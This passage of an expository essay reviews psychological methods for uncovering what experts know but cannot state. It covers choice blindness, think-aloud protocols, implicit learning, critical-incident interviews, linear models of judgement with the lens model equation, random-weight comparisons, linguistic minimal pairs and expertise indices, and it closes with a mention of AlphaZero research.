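Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) as they happened, and no more than 26% when swaps they identified in a later interview are included. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Unlimited time to choose helped somewhat, but they still noticed at most 27% of the swaps as they happened. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Of the participants who missed every swap, 84% believed that they would have noticed one.

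People explained choices they had not made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Some mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been a reason for the original choice. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. Others mentioned a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face, so at least some of what people said came from their real choice.

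The experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows that a fluent and confident explanation can be false without the speaker knowing it, so an interviewer cannot tell whether an expert's stated reasons are true by how convincing they sound. It does not show that most explanations are made up. Choosing between strangers' faces has no right answer and little at stake, and the researchers have no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps at once if they had been told to look for them. An expert defending a diagnosis would probably be more alert.

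### Thinking aloud instead of explaining afterwards

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's review had mostly asked for the wrong kind of report. They argued that people can report what they attended to, because it is in short-term memory at the time and they may be able to retrieve it later. If asked for anything else, people have to infer an answer. So the best method is to have people say whatever they are thinking while they do the task, without explaining it. The record of what they say is called a think-aloud protocol. A chess player thinking aloud might say "if I take the bishop, he checks me", but if asked about the move an hour later, she might give a general reason, such as that she likes to control the centre.

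Ericsson and Simon found several faults with the questions in the earlier experiments. Some invited people to theorise. For example, a participant was asked why he supposed he had taken more electric shock than average, but he had never compared himself with the others, so he had no comparison to remember. Other questions were about how people would have reacted under different conditions, which they could not remember because it had not happened. Many questions also came too long after the event. In the stocking experiment, a shopper who never paid attention to the position of the stockings had no memory of it to report.

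When people report what they are attending to, their words usually match what they do. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated the rule they were following on each trial, and where they put the card contradicted what they had said on only 11 of 34,408 trials. Thinking aloud can also catch steps that people forget. When Durkin had people solve block puzzles aloud, some reported sudden insights, but she could always find the steps that led to them in what they had already said.

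Asking people to talk while they work might change how they think. Fox, Ericsson and Best, in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that people who thought aloud took longer but performed about as well as people who worked in silence. People who had to describe or explain their thinking performed better than the silent group, so explaining did change how they did the task. Talking may still hurt performance on some tasks, since some experiments have found that it makes people worse at recognising faces and at solving problems that need an insight.

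Ericsson and Simon acknowledge that their reply does not cover knowledge that people use without attending to it. People recognise a familiar face without holding its separate features in short-term memory, so they can report only the result. The same is true of skills that people have practised until they are automatic. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run faster but leaves fewer intermediate results to inspect. In a 1935 study by Rees and Israel, people solved a long series of anagrams that all scrambled the letters in the same way. They came to favour solutions that fitted the pattern, even when an anagram had another solution, but did not report noticing the pattern. Chess grandmasters thinking aloud also tend to leave out whatever led them straight to a move.

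Experts most need help explaining these skills. If intuition is recognition, as Simon himself held, a nurse who thinks aloud will say that an infant looks ill and may never mention what made her think so. An observer has good reason to believe what an expert says while thinking aloud, but cannot conclude that she has said everything.

### Learning a pattern without being able to state it

Arthur Reber's experiments on artificial grammars, which he began publishing in 1967, are the standard evidence that people can learn a structure they cannot report. Each grammar was a set of points joined by one-way arrows, each labelled with a letter. Following the arrows from the start to an exit spells out a grammatical string. A simple grammar might require a T, then any number of Ps, then an S, which allows TS, TPS and TPPS. Reber's grammars had more branches and loops, so their strings looked arbitrary.

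Participants first memorised a set of grammatical strings. The experimenter told them only afterwards that the strings followed complex rules, and asked them to classify new strings as grammatical or ungrammatical. They typically got about 65% right, where guessing would give 50%, but they could not state the rules. This shows real but modest knowledge. If a participant knew the answer for some strings and guessed the rest, a score of 65% would mean she knew the answer for about 30% of them.

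Reber took the results to show that people had unconsciously abstracted the rules of the grammar. But they may have learned something much simpler. Someone who has seen only strings from the simple grammar above could reject TSP without knowing the rule, because she has never seen S followed by P. PPS is a better test, because each pair of neighbouring letters in it is familiar, but a grammatical string cannot start with P.

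In *Synthetic grammar learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) gave people strings of this second sort, with familiar pairs in the wrong places. The participants' judgements were extremely poor, although still better than chance. In another experiment, they used a recognition test to measure which pairs people knew explicitly. That knowledge appeared to be enough to explain how well people did on a standard sorting test. This evidence suggests that Reber's participants could not state the rules mainly because they had not learned them, and that they had learned which letters go together and could show this when tested.

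Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, made a more general objection to claims of unconscious learning. Asking people to state the rules is a less sensitive test of their knowledge than asking them to sort strings. A participant may remember seeing T and P together just well enough to affect her judgement of a string, but not well enough to mention it unprompted. Researchers who compare her sorting with her answer to an open question may then conclude that her knowledge is unconscious, when the question was just not sensitive enough to detect it. Shanks and St. John concluded that nobody had satisfactorily established that people learn unconsciously.

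Johansson and colleagues defend relying mainly on what participants said spontaneously by pointing out that being unaware of an influence in an ordinary situation is different from being unaware of it under the most searching questions possible. That seems right, and it matters for recovering what experts know. Even if Shanks and St. John are correct, participants who could recognise a pair of letters still did not state it when asked an open question. The experimenters could ask about pairs because they knew the grammar, whereas someone interviewing a nurse does not know in advance which cues to ask about.

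### How much experts leave out

To measure what someone leaves out, we need a record of what she knew other than what she said. Ericsson and Simon describe experiments by A. Wilson (not Nisbett's co-author) that provided one. People learning a concept wrote down the rule they were using and then sorted a set of test items. A week later they sorted the items again from their own written rules, and strangers sorted them from the same rules. The learners' second sorting agreed more closely with the strangers' sorting than with their own first one. So the learners had known something the first time that they hadn't written down, and they had lost it a week later.

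The gap was small, since all the sortings agreed fairly closely. It was largest partway through learning, when people were working with complicated hypotheses. The written rules averaged only about eight words, and Ericsson and Simon suggest that asking for a rule may have been a poor way to find out what people knew.

People often say that real experts leave out about 70% of their decisions, a figure that comes from studies of surgeons by Clark, Sullivan and colleagues. Surgeons described or taught a procedure in their own way, and the researchers compared what they said with a fuller list of steps, compiled from structured interviews with surgeons about the same procedure. The 70% is therefore a share of the decisions on that list.

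The list came from interviews, so every decision on it is one that some surgeon could state when asked in the right way. The figure therefore cannot show that surgeons are unable to state 70% of what they know. Decisions that no surgeon could state are missing from the list, so the true share of omissions could be higher than 70%. It could also be lower, because the list combines several surgeons' accounts and may include a decision that one of them never makes. And if a procedure involves only five decisions, each omission adds 20 percentage points to a surgeon's rate. The studies are good evidence that a surgeon's own description is a poor substitute for a careful interview, but little evidence of how much would remain unsaid after one.

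### Interviewing about particular incidents

The critical decision method is a way of interviewing experts that Gary Klein and colleagues developed from John Flanagan's critical incident technique. The interviewer avoids general questions such as "how do you recognise an infection?" and takes the expert through one event several times:

1. The expert picks a difficult incident in which her own judgement made a difference, and tells the story from beginning to end.
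2. The interviewer tells the story back to her. Together they put the events in order and mark the points at which she made a decision or changed her view of what was happening.
3. The interviewer goes through those points in turn and asks what she saw and heard, what she expected to happen, what she was trying to achieve and what else she considered doing.
4. The interviewer asks what she would have done if some detail had been different, and what a less experienced person might have missed.

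Ericsson and Simon's account of memory explains why the early steps work better than a general question. An expert can remember a particular incident, but if she has to describe her general method, she is likely to fall back on theory. The incident may be years old, though, and she may remember only part of what she noticed. Ericsson and Simon also rule out the questions in the fourth step as a source of memories, because they concern events that never took place.

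These questions may still be useful because they get the expert to make new judgements. If the interviewer asks a nurse whether she would have worried had the infant's colour been normal, she has to judge a slightly different case, and the interviewer can compare her answer with her judgement of the real infant. She may answer using the same skill she used on the ward, even if she cannot describe it, though she is now imagining an infant rather than looking at one.

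Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used this method with the neonatal nurses. Some of the cues they found were missing from the medical literature, which is evidence against the most obvious way of applying Nisbett and Wilson's argument. If the nurses had only been reporting what would plausibly make someone suspect an infection, we would expect them to name the signs in their textbooks. A few of the cues even pointed the other way in adults, and the nurses would have been especially unlikely to name those. But the nurses could still have been reporting beliefs that they passed on to each other on the ward, and a nurse could hold such a belief without relying on it when she looked at an infant.

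The interviews also could not establish how well the cues predict infection. A nurse asked for a case where her judgement made a difference is likely to choose one where she was right, and she describes what she saw already knowing that the infant was ill. She has no similar reason to remember an infant who looked the same but turned out to be healthy. Before a ward teaches new nurses to rely on the cues, it would be worth having experienced nurses record what they see in each infant before the blood results come back, then checking how often the cues appear in infants without an infection.

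## Statistical models of expert judgement

A statistical model can be built from an expert's judgements without asking her to explain them, as an interview would. A researcher records her judgements on many cases, describes each case in numbers, and looks for a formula that gives the same judgements. This formula is a recovered rule, meaning an explicit statement or model proposed as what the expert was relying on. Psychologists have been fitting such formulas since the 1950s.

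Fitting a formula to an expert is different from fitting one to the truth. Suppose a hospital wants a formula for spotting infections in newborn infants. If it knows which past infants had an infection, it can fit the formula to that fact, and its nurses' opinions play no part. If it doesn't know, or if it wants to find out what the nurses rely on, it can fit the formula to their judgements instead:

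1. List the cues available to the nurse and give each one a number, such as a temperature or a score for skin colour.
2. Have her rate a large set of infants for how likely each is to have an infection.
3. Use linear regression to find the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to her ratings.
4. Apply the same weights to new infants.

The formula has the form Ŷ = b₀ + b₁X₁ + … + bₖXₖ, where the Xs are the cues, the bs are the weights, and Ŷ is the nurse's predicted rating. The calculation does not use any information about whether the infants really had infections. Psychologists call the procedure "bootstrapping" when the formula then replaces the expert (statisticians use the same word for an unrelated method of resampling data). In many studies, such formulas have been more accurate than the people whose judgements they were fitted to.

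### The lens model equation

The usual way to explain this result comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. He pictured the truth on one side, a person's judgement on the other, and the cues in between, like a lens through which the person sees the truth. An infection affects an infant's temperature, colour and behaviour, each of which is an unreliable sign, and the nurse combines the signs into a judgement. An investigator can therefore fit two formulas to the same cues, one that predicts the truth and one that predicts the judgement. In 1964 Kenneth Hammond and colleagues expressed the relation between them in an equation, which Ledyard Tucker put into its standard form:

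rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Every term is a correlation, so 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relation.

- rₐ, called achievement, is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the truth.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the truth and the best linear formula for predicting it from the cues. It measures how predictable the environment is.
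- Rₛ is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the best linear formula for predicting those. It measures how closely she keeps to a fixed weighting of the cues.
- G, called matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if the expert weights the cues roughly as she should.
- C is the correlation between the residuals, which are what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert tends to rate an infant higher than her own formula would when the infant is in fact sicker than the cues suggest.

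The equation follows from a property of regression. Each formula splits what it predicts into a weighted sum of the cues and a residual, and the residual is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of those cues. The truth and the judgement can therefore be related only through their weighted sums or their residuals. If both are scaled to have a variance of 1, the weighted sums have standard deviations of Rₑ and Rₛ, and the residuals have standard deviations of √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²). Multiplying the correlation between the weighted sums by their standard deviations, doing the same for the residuals, and adding the two products gives the equation. It is an identity, so it holds for any set of cases and requires no assumption about how the expert thinks.

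If her formula replaces her, Rₛ becomes 1, because a formula follows its own weights perfectly. The second term disappears, and the formula's accuracy is G·Rₑ.

Suppose Rₑ = 0.80, Rₛ = 0.75, G = 0.90 and C = 0.10. The first term is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54. The second is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.66, or about 0.04, so the expert's accuracy is about 0.58. Her formula's accuracy is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72.

Lewis Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when the formula outperforms the expert. She loses G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) in accuracy by departing from her usual weights, which is 0.18 in this example. If some of those departures are well judged, she gains C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²). Here, she would need a C above about 0.45 to outperform her formula. C measures valid knowledge that the formula has missed, so an expert can have some such knowledge and still do worse than the formula.

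### How models compare with the experts they copy

Goldberg tested this with 29 clinical psychologists and 861 psychiatric patients clearly diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. The psychologists saw each patient's scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic. Clinicians believed that the pattern of scores was what mattered, so a linear formula, which adds up the separate scales, seemed likely to work badly.

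The average psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average model's predictions correlated 0.31. The gain is small, but 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. Goldberg also fitted models to some of the cases and compared them with the psychologists on the remaining, held-out cases. Even when he fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients, they did better than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons. The result varied between hospitals. In one sample of 181 patients, the average psychologist's ratings correlated 0.20 with the diagnoses, and the average model's predictions correlated 0.13.

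The averaged ratings of all 29 psychologists, however, correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a model of those averages correlated only 0.33. For a typical psychologist, C in the equation was 0.08, and she would have needed about 0.13 to match her model. Averaging cancels much of the random variation in individual ratings, which raised C to 0.13 and lowered the value needed to about 0.09. So the psychologists shared a little valid knowledge that a linear model could not capture, but in any one psychologist's ratings the random variation outweighed it.

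Robyn Dawes did a similar study of a graduate admissions committee in 1971, one of 35 such studies listed in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016). Dawes's study covered 111 judgements based on four cues. The model of the committee's judgements predicted faculty's later ratings of the students better than the committee did, with a correlation 0.06 higher. Faculty could rate only students who had enrolled, so the study cannot show how well the committee or the model identified applicants who should have been rejected. In another of the listed studies, 98 psychology graduate students predicted other students' first-year grades, and models of their judgements had a correlation with the actual grades 0.17 higher than their own predictions did.

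People were more accurate than models of their own judgement in 10 of the 39 tasks that Kaufmann and Wittmann list from medicine, business, education and psychology. The largest of these differences came from a study in which people estimated patients' IQs from inkblot test results. Clinical experts did better than their models by 0.14 and 0.17, but students did better than theirs by 0.19, so the advantage doesn't seem to have come from clinical experience. The study also used only 30 profiles, which is too few to reliably estimate weights for the ten cues in each.

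The widest survey is *Determinants of linear judgment*, a working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007). It covers almost 320,000 judgements in 259 task environments from 78 papers, while the article published in 2008 covers 249 environments. In the working paper, people's accuracy averaged 0.55 and their models' accuracy averaged 0.64. The other terms averaged 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Rₑ, 0.80 for Rₛ and 0.05 for C.

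On average, models improved on experts less than on novices. Novices scored 0.56 and their models 0.67, while experts scored 0.49 and their models 0.51. C was 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts, as we would expect if experts know things that a weighted sum leaves out.

However, part of this difference comes from the tasks. Most of the environments with novices were laboratory exercises, and where a paper gave no value for C, Karelaia and Hogarth usually assumed it was zero. Only 27 environments involved experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann, who left out studies in which people received feedback or could learn, found no clear evidence that the advantage of models depends on expertise. So it is uncertain how much better a model would do than an expert, and in some fields it might do no better.

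### Random weights and equal weights

One explanation for the success of these models is that experts know how to weight the cues but apply the weights inconsistently. Dudycha and Naylor concluded this in 1966 and suggested that once we have a person's strategy, we should use it in place of the person. If they were right, the model would contain the expert's knowledge without the inconsistency.

The strongest evidence against this reading is that a formula can beat experts without copying anyone's weights. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even linear models with random weights are better than real judges. In 1974 he and Bernard Corrigan reported that random positive weights, applied the same way to every case, on average matched or outperformed human judges in five prediction tasks. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision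 Making* calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are the best ones for predicting the outcome and "improper" otherwise. Dawes found that improper models also did better than clinical intuition, and that giving every cue equal weight worked well.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the comparison with hiring decisions. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. For each candidate, a psychologist combined ratings on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, into an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel combined the same seven ratings by formula and compared the results with supervisors' later ratings of how well each person did the job.

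They tried two kinds of random weights, all between 0 and 0.5. In one, they drew seven weights and used them for every candidate. In the other, they drew new weights for each candidate. They ran each simulation 10,000 times. The table gives the correlations with job performance. For the random weights, these are averages over the runs.

| Way of combining the seven ratings | Company A (231 candidates) | Company B, first sample (195) | Company B, second sample (421) |
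|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' judgement | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for all candidates | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

At Company B, the psychologists did about as well as a formula whose weights changed at random from one candidate to the next. Fixed random weights beat them in all 10,000 runs in both samples, and in 77% of runs at Company A. The psychologists did worse even though they may have known more about the candidates than the seven ratings, from reading their CVs and meeting them.

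The comparison may somewhat understate the accuracy of individual psychologists, because each figure pools the judgements of between 23 and 30 of them. If some were stricter than others, the pooled correlation would fall even if each was perfectly consistent. Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per psychologist to measure each one's accuracy separately.

Random weights work so well because most cues in such tasks predict the outcome in the same direction and correlate with each other. Suppose two cues correlate at 0.5, and one formula gives the first cue twice the weight of the second while another does the opposite. The two formulas' scores still correlate at 0.93, so a person who reversed the importance of the cues would lose hardly any accuracy.

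The accuracy of any weighted sum of the cues is Rₑ multiplied by its correlation with the best-fitting weighted sum. The average G of the fixed random weights is therefore their average accuracy divided by that of the best-fitting weights. This is about 0.72 at Company A and 0.85 and 0.80 in the two samples from Company B. The people in Karelaia and Hogarth's survey averaged 0.81. The tasks are different, so the comparison is rough, but a G of 0.8 is not good evidence that someone has learned the right weights.

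A model may therefore outperform an expert only because it is consistent. To argue that it has captured her insight, one would need to show that it also does better than equal weights on the same cues. Yu and Kuncel did not fit models of their psychologists, so their data do not show how such models would compare with equal weights.

Random weights still contain some knowledge. Yu and Kuncel made all of them positive because they expected people with higher ratings to do better at the job. Dawes likewise coded each cue so that a higher value went with a higher outcome, or consistently with a lower one. Somebody has to choose the cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. This takes little skill when the cues are leadership and motivation, but much more for the MMPI, where Goldberg reports a formula that adds three scales and subtracts two others, all with equal weight.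 The formula correlated 0.44 with the diagnoses, better than any of the 29 psychologists, but nobody could have written it without knowing which scales to use and which to subtract.

Direction matters just as much for the neonatal nurses' cues that point the opposite way in adults. A doctor who read those cues as she would in an adult would be consistently wrong. A model fitted to experienced nurses' judgements could recover the right direction for each cue if it included those cues and enough cases. With few cases and heavily overlapping cues, a regression can get a cue's direction wrong by chance.

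### Hoffman's caveat

An expert may not think in the way a model's formula suggests, even if the model predicts her judgements very well. Paul Hoffman made this point in 1960 by calling such models "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Similarly, a formula and an expert can give similar answers by different processes. Goldberg agreed that using regression models to explain how clinicians combine cues was "probably somewhat" inappropriate, though he thought there was little dispute about the models' power to predict.

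Linear models of two experts can be almost identical even when the experts follow quite different rules. Suppose that half of all infants show one sign, half show another, and the signs are independent. One nurse raises the alarm only if an infant has both signs, and another raises it if the infant has either. They will disagree about half the infants. But regression gives both nurses a weight of 0.5 for each sign, and each nurse's model correlates 0.82 with her judgements. The models differ only in the constant b₀, which an investigator would naturally take to mean that the second nurse is more cautious. This is one case of the general problem that different hidden rules can produce the same or similar outputs.

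A 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, which Goldberg describes, shows that a linear model can do well even when the true rule is not linear. People learned to judge objects that varied in size, shape and colour, and the correct answer depended on how these features combined. By the end of training, one participant's judgements correlated 0.84 with the correct answers, and a linear model of those judgements correlated 0.89. The experimenters had created the true rule, so they knew the linear model had the wrong form. It was more accurate than the participant because it approximated the rule fairly well and had none of his random error.

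Karelaia and Hogarth raise a related difficulty, which is that regression gives each cue a single weight for all cases, whereas Brunswik thought that people use cues interchangeably, relying on whichever is available. A doctor might go by a patient's breathing when she can hear it clearly and by the colour of his lips when she can't. A regression model of her judgements would give both signs some weight in every case, though she may never use both in the same case.

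A model also copies an expert's mistakes if they are consistent enough. Cronbach and Gleser pointed out in 1965 that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of their judgements will weight it wrongly too. If an admissions committee always gives extra credit to applicants from famous colleges, the model will do the same, whether or not those applicants perform better. A large weight on a cue is evidence that the expert's judgement varies with that cue, but not that the cue predicts the outcome.

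### What the residual contains

If consistency explains much of a model's advantage, the most interesting part of an expert's knowledge may be in what the model fails to predict. Suppose infants have an infection exactly when both signs are present, so the nurse who raises the alarm only in those cases is always right. The best linear formula for the truth is then the same as the best linear formula for her judgements, so G is 1 and both Rₑ and Rₛ are 0.82. The residuals are identical too, so C is 1. The equation gives her an accuracy of 0.67 + 0.33 = 1, against 0.82 for her model. Replacing her with the model would lose the part of her skill that a weighted sum cannot capture.

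The example also shows that Rₛ is a misleading measure of consistency, although Karelaia and Hogarth and many others use it as one. This nurse always judges the same case the same way, but her Rₛ is only 0.82 because her rule isn't linear. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) closely relate Rₛ to "occasion noise", which is variation in how one person judges the same case at different times. They also leave the C term out of the equation because it is usually small enough to ignore. Omitting C is reasonable for estimating accuracy but not for recovering what an expert knows, since C may be the only sign of what the model has missed.

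Having the expert judge some cases twice, without telling her which ones, separates noise from an unrecognised rule. Goldberg says that linear models predict many experts' judgements about as well as the experts' own repeated judgements do. Such a model can still miss part of an expert's rule, because a model adds no noise of its own and so can predict better than that. If an expert's first and second judgements correlate at 0.64, the steady part of her judgement accounts for 64% of the variation. A perfect model of that part would correlate √0.64, or 0.80, with either set of judgements. A linear model that correlates 0.64 with them accounts for 41% of the variation, so it misses more than a third of the steady part.

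C is positive when some of what the model misses is valid, but it doesn't identify what the expert knows. She may be combining the listed cues nonlinearly, or using a cue that the investigator never listed. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.13 when people had to find or estimate the cues themselves and 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them as numbers. They suggest that people in the first kind of study were using information that the investigators had not recorded. Most of the studies were of the second kind, in which someone else has already observed the cues. A nurse skilled at noticing slight changes in an infant's colour can't show that skill if she receives the colour as a score.

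C can also be positive without any knowledge of the case. In Dawes's study, faculty gave the later ratings. If the committee and the faculty both favoured confident students, and confidence was not among the four cues, their residuals would correlate even if confident students did no better work. The investigator needs a measure of the truth that the expert's opinions and prejudices do not affect, as with the physician who spread typhoid while checking for it.

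Defenders of expert judgement often point to rare facts that should override any formula. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book began the debate over whether formulas or clinicians predict better, called these "broken-leg" cues. A formula may predict well which evenings a man goes to the cinema, but someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. Yu and Kuncel accept that experts may notice such facts, but argue that they are rare and that people see them too often, so the mistaken exceptions cancel out the good ones. Their argument is about average accuracy, and an expert may gain nothing overall from making exceptions even though some of them rest on real knowledge. A correlation also gives equal weight to a missed infection and a false alarm of the same size, although a hospital would not consider them equally bad.

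The expert knowledge that survives the objection from random weights is mostly knowledge of which cues matter, whether each raises or lowers the prediction, and when the usual weighting fails. A regression can estimate a cue's direction once someone includes it, but it cannot identify a cue that nobody has measured. To look for one, an investigator could start with the cases in which the expert departed furthest from the model of her judgements and turned out to be right. Some of these departures will be lucky errors, so the expert should judge the cases again without being told the outcome or her earlier answer. If she departs from the model in the same direction again, the case is worth examining for a cue that the model lacks.

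## Comparing outputs to locate the hidden distinction

Another way to look for an unlisted cue is to compare two nearly identical cases that the expert judges differently. If an infant alarms a nurse, any of the infant's features might be the reason. But if she isn't worried about another infant who differs only in his breathing, then the breathing made the difference. The first infant's breathing may alarm her only when some other sign is also present, but the contrast still rules out every explanation that relies only on what the two infants have in common.

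Real infants never match this closely. Linguists can get much closer matches because they can invent sentences and change one thing at a time. They call two sentences that differ in only one relevant respect a minimal pair.

### Why people reject "Who do you wanna win?"

English speakers often shorten "want to" to "wanna". Most accept "Who do you wanna beat?" but reject "Who do you wanna win?" as a way of asking which contestant someone supports, though few can say why.

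The rejected sentence alone has several possible explanations. "Wanna" might not work in questions, or might not go with "who", but "Who do you wanna beat?" is fine, which rules out both. Asking about winning might be the problem, but "Who do you want to win?" is also fine. So the problem appears only when "wanna" and "win" occur together.

"Beat" and "win" also differ in meaning, so a better test uses the same verb in both cases. "Who do you want to leave?" can mean either "Whom would you like to walk out on?" or "Whom would you like to see go?" "Who do you wanna leave?" can only have the first meaning. So "want to" can't become "wanna" here when "who" stands for the person who does the leaving.

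A common explanation in linguistics starts from possible answers to the questions. In "I want to beat Ann", the name comes after the verb. In "I want Ann to win", it comes between "want" and "to". On this account, "who" starts out where "Ann" is and moves to the front of the question, leaving a silent gap behind:

- Who do you want to beat __?
- Who do you want __ to win?

The proposed rule is that "want" and "to" can merge only if nothing comes between them, not even a silent gap. This also explains the "leave" example, because there is a gap after "want" only when "who" refers to the person leaving.

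Other linguists explain the same judgements without silent gaps. They treat "wanna" as a separate verb that must come directly before another verb. Its subject must do both the wanting and the acting, so "I wanna win" can only mean that I want to be the winner. "Who do you wanna win?" would therefore make the listener the winner, leaving "who" with no role in the sentence.

Choosing between these explanations requires a sentence on which they disagree. "I want to smoke indoors to be illegal" is clumsy, but it can mean that I would like indoor smoking to be against the law. "I wanna smoke indoors to be illegal" can only mean that I want to smoke indoors in order to break the law. No question word has moved in this sentence, so there is no gap after "want", and the gap rule wrongly allows "wanna" with both meanings. The rival explanation correctly rules out "wanna" with the first meaning, because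 the speaker then wants a ban rather than to smoke. A defender of the gap rule can add a condition about which "to" may merge with "want", and the two explanations then agree about all these sentences again. Whether speakers actually use either rule is a separate question.

### Do ordinary speakers agree with linguists?

A minimal pair is useful only if people judge the two sentences differently. Linguists have usually checked this informally, relying on their own judgments and those of a few colleagues. Critics worry that a linguist who knows what a theory predicts may start to judge sentences to match the prediction.

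Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, tested how much this matters. They drew 150 pairs of sentences at random from articles about English published between 2001 and 2010 in *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of theoretical linguistics, and later dropped one pair because it was a duplicate. Each pair had a sentence that a linguist had marked as bad or doubtful and a similar one that was supposed to be better. They tested eight versions of each pair, each with different words, so the result wouldn't depend on the wording of one example.

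They recruited 936 people online and divided them among three tasks. One group saw the two sentences together and picked the better one. A second group rated sentences one at a time on a seven-point scale, and the third gave each sentence a number relative to a reference sentence worth 100.

When people chose between the two sentences, they significantly preferred the one the linguist had preferred in 141 of the 149 pairs (about 95%, with a margin of error of 5 to 6 percentage points). Across all three tasks and five ways of analysing the results, agreement ranged from 85% to 99%. The analysis that gave 95% for direct choices gave only 85% to 89% for separate ratings. Sprouse and colleagues attribute this difference to direct choice being more sensitive, which is a reason to show an expert two cases together as well as asking her to rate each one.

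In two of the eight remaining pairs, people preferred the sentence the linguist had marked as worse in all three tasks. For example, a linguist had accepted "There is likely to appear a man" and rejected "There is likely a man to appear", but participants preferred the second. In two other pairs, none of the tasks showed a difference. The linguists may have been wrong about these pairs. But participants saw the sentences in writing, and may have misread some that sound fine with the right intonation.

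The study covered only judgements of how acceptable a sentence sounds. It excluded the roughly 23% of English examples in the journal that involved judgements about meaning, such as whether "Who do you wanna leave?" is ambiguous. *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one successful replication, by Mahowald and colleagues in 2016. They found that differences in acceptability between sentences range from very large to small or nonexistent, so some published contrasts are much better evidence than others.

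Even a real difference in how two sentences sound may not come from grammar. One sentence may describe a less plausible event or use a rarer word. Using the same words in both sentences rules out some of these explanations, but a linguist has to think of the others and test them separately.

### Comparing experts with each other

Almost any native speaker can judge sentences, so it was easy to find 936 people. A hospital may have only a few experienced nurses, and it may not know which of their judgements were right. In *Empirical assessment of expertise*, Weiss and Shanteau (2003) proposed a measure that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They argue that an expert must discriminate, judging different cases differently, and be consistent, judging similar cases alike. Their index divides discrimination by inconsistency.

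Suppose two nurses rate how likely each of three infants is to have an infection, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each nurse rates every infant's record twice, with the records disguised to hide the repetition.

| | Infant 1 | Infant 2 | Infant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 10, 20 | 45, 55 | 80, 90 |
| Nurse B | 30, 50 | 40, 60 | 50, 70 |

One way to measure discrimination is the variance of a nurse's average ratings for the three infants. Nurse A's averages are 15, 50 and 85, which have a variance of 1,225. Nurse B's are 40, 50 and 60, with a variance of 100. Inconsistency is the variance between two ratings of the same infant, which is 50 for Nurse A and 200 for Nurse B. Dividing discrimination by inconsistency gives an index of 24.5 for Nurse A and 0.5 for Nurse B. Someone rating these infants at random would typically score about as well as Nurse B.

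Either quality is easy to achieve without the other. A nurse who gives every infant a score of 50 is perfectly consistent but doesn't discriminate between them, while one who picks scores at random uses the whole scale but is inconsistent. The index also depends on the cases, because anyone can consistently separate a dying infant from a healthy one. Two people's index values are therefore comparable only if they judged the same cases.

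Weiss and Shanteau used the index in two studies to distinguish experts from non-experts. The ratings used to calculate it can also help to find out what an expert is responding to, which the index itself doesn't identify. If Nurse A always rates infant 3 far above infant 1, while trainees rate them about the same, she is responding to a difference that the trainees miss. The investigator can then look for other infants whom she rates as highly as infant 3 but who are more like infant 1.

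A high score doesn't mean the judgements are correct. A nurse who rated infants only by birth weight would discriminate between them and never contradict herself, so she would score highly even if weight had nothing to do with infection. A low score is therefore stronger evidence against expertise than a high score is for it.

Checking whether experts agree doesn't solve this problem, because they may agree on the same mistakes. Suppose two doctors each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. They will both be right or both be wrong in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of cases. If they agree in 95% of cases instead, they may be much more accurate than we supposed, since independent judges would each have to be right about 97% of the time to agree that often. Or they may have learned the same mistakes. Two doctors who rely on the same misleading sign will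 agree whenever it is their only guide, however often it misleads them.

The same problem limits how much agreement between linguists and other speakers can prove. Sprouse and colleagues point out that two methods that agree may both be right or both be wrong. Shared error is probably less of a danger for language than for medicine, though. Whether an infant has an infection doesn't depend on what nurses think, but what is acceptable in English depends on what English speakers accept, so they can't easily all be wrong about it.

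### Good chess moves and nearly good ones

An investigator can also compare what an expert chose with what she nearly chose. A chess player may not remember the moves she rejected, but a chess program can record them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used such records to look for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

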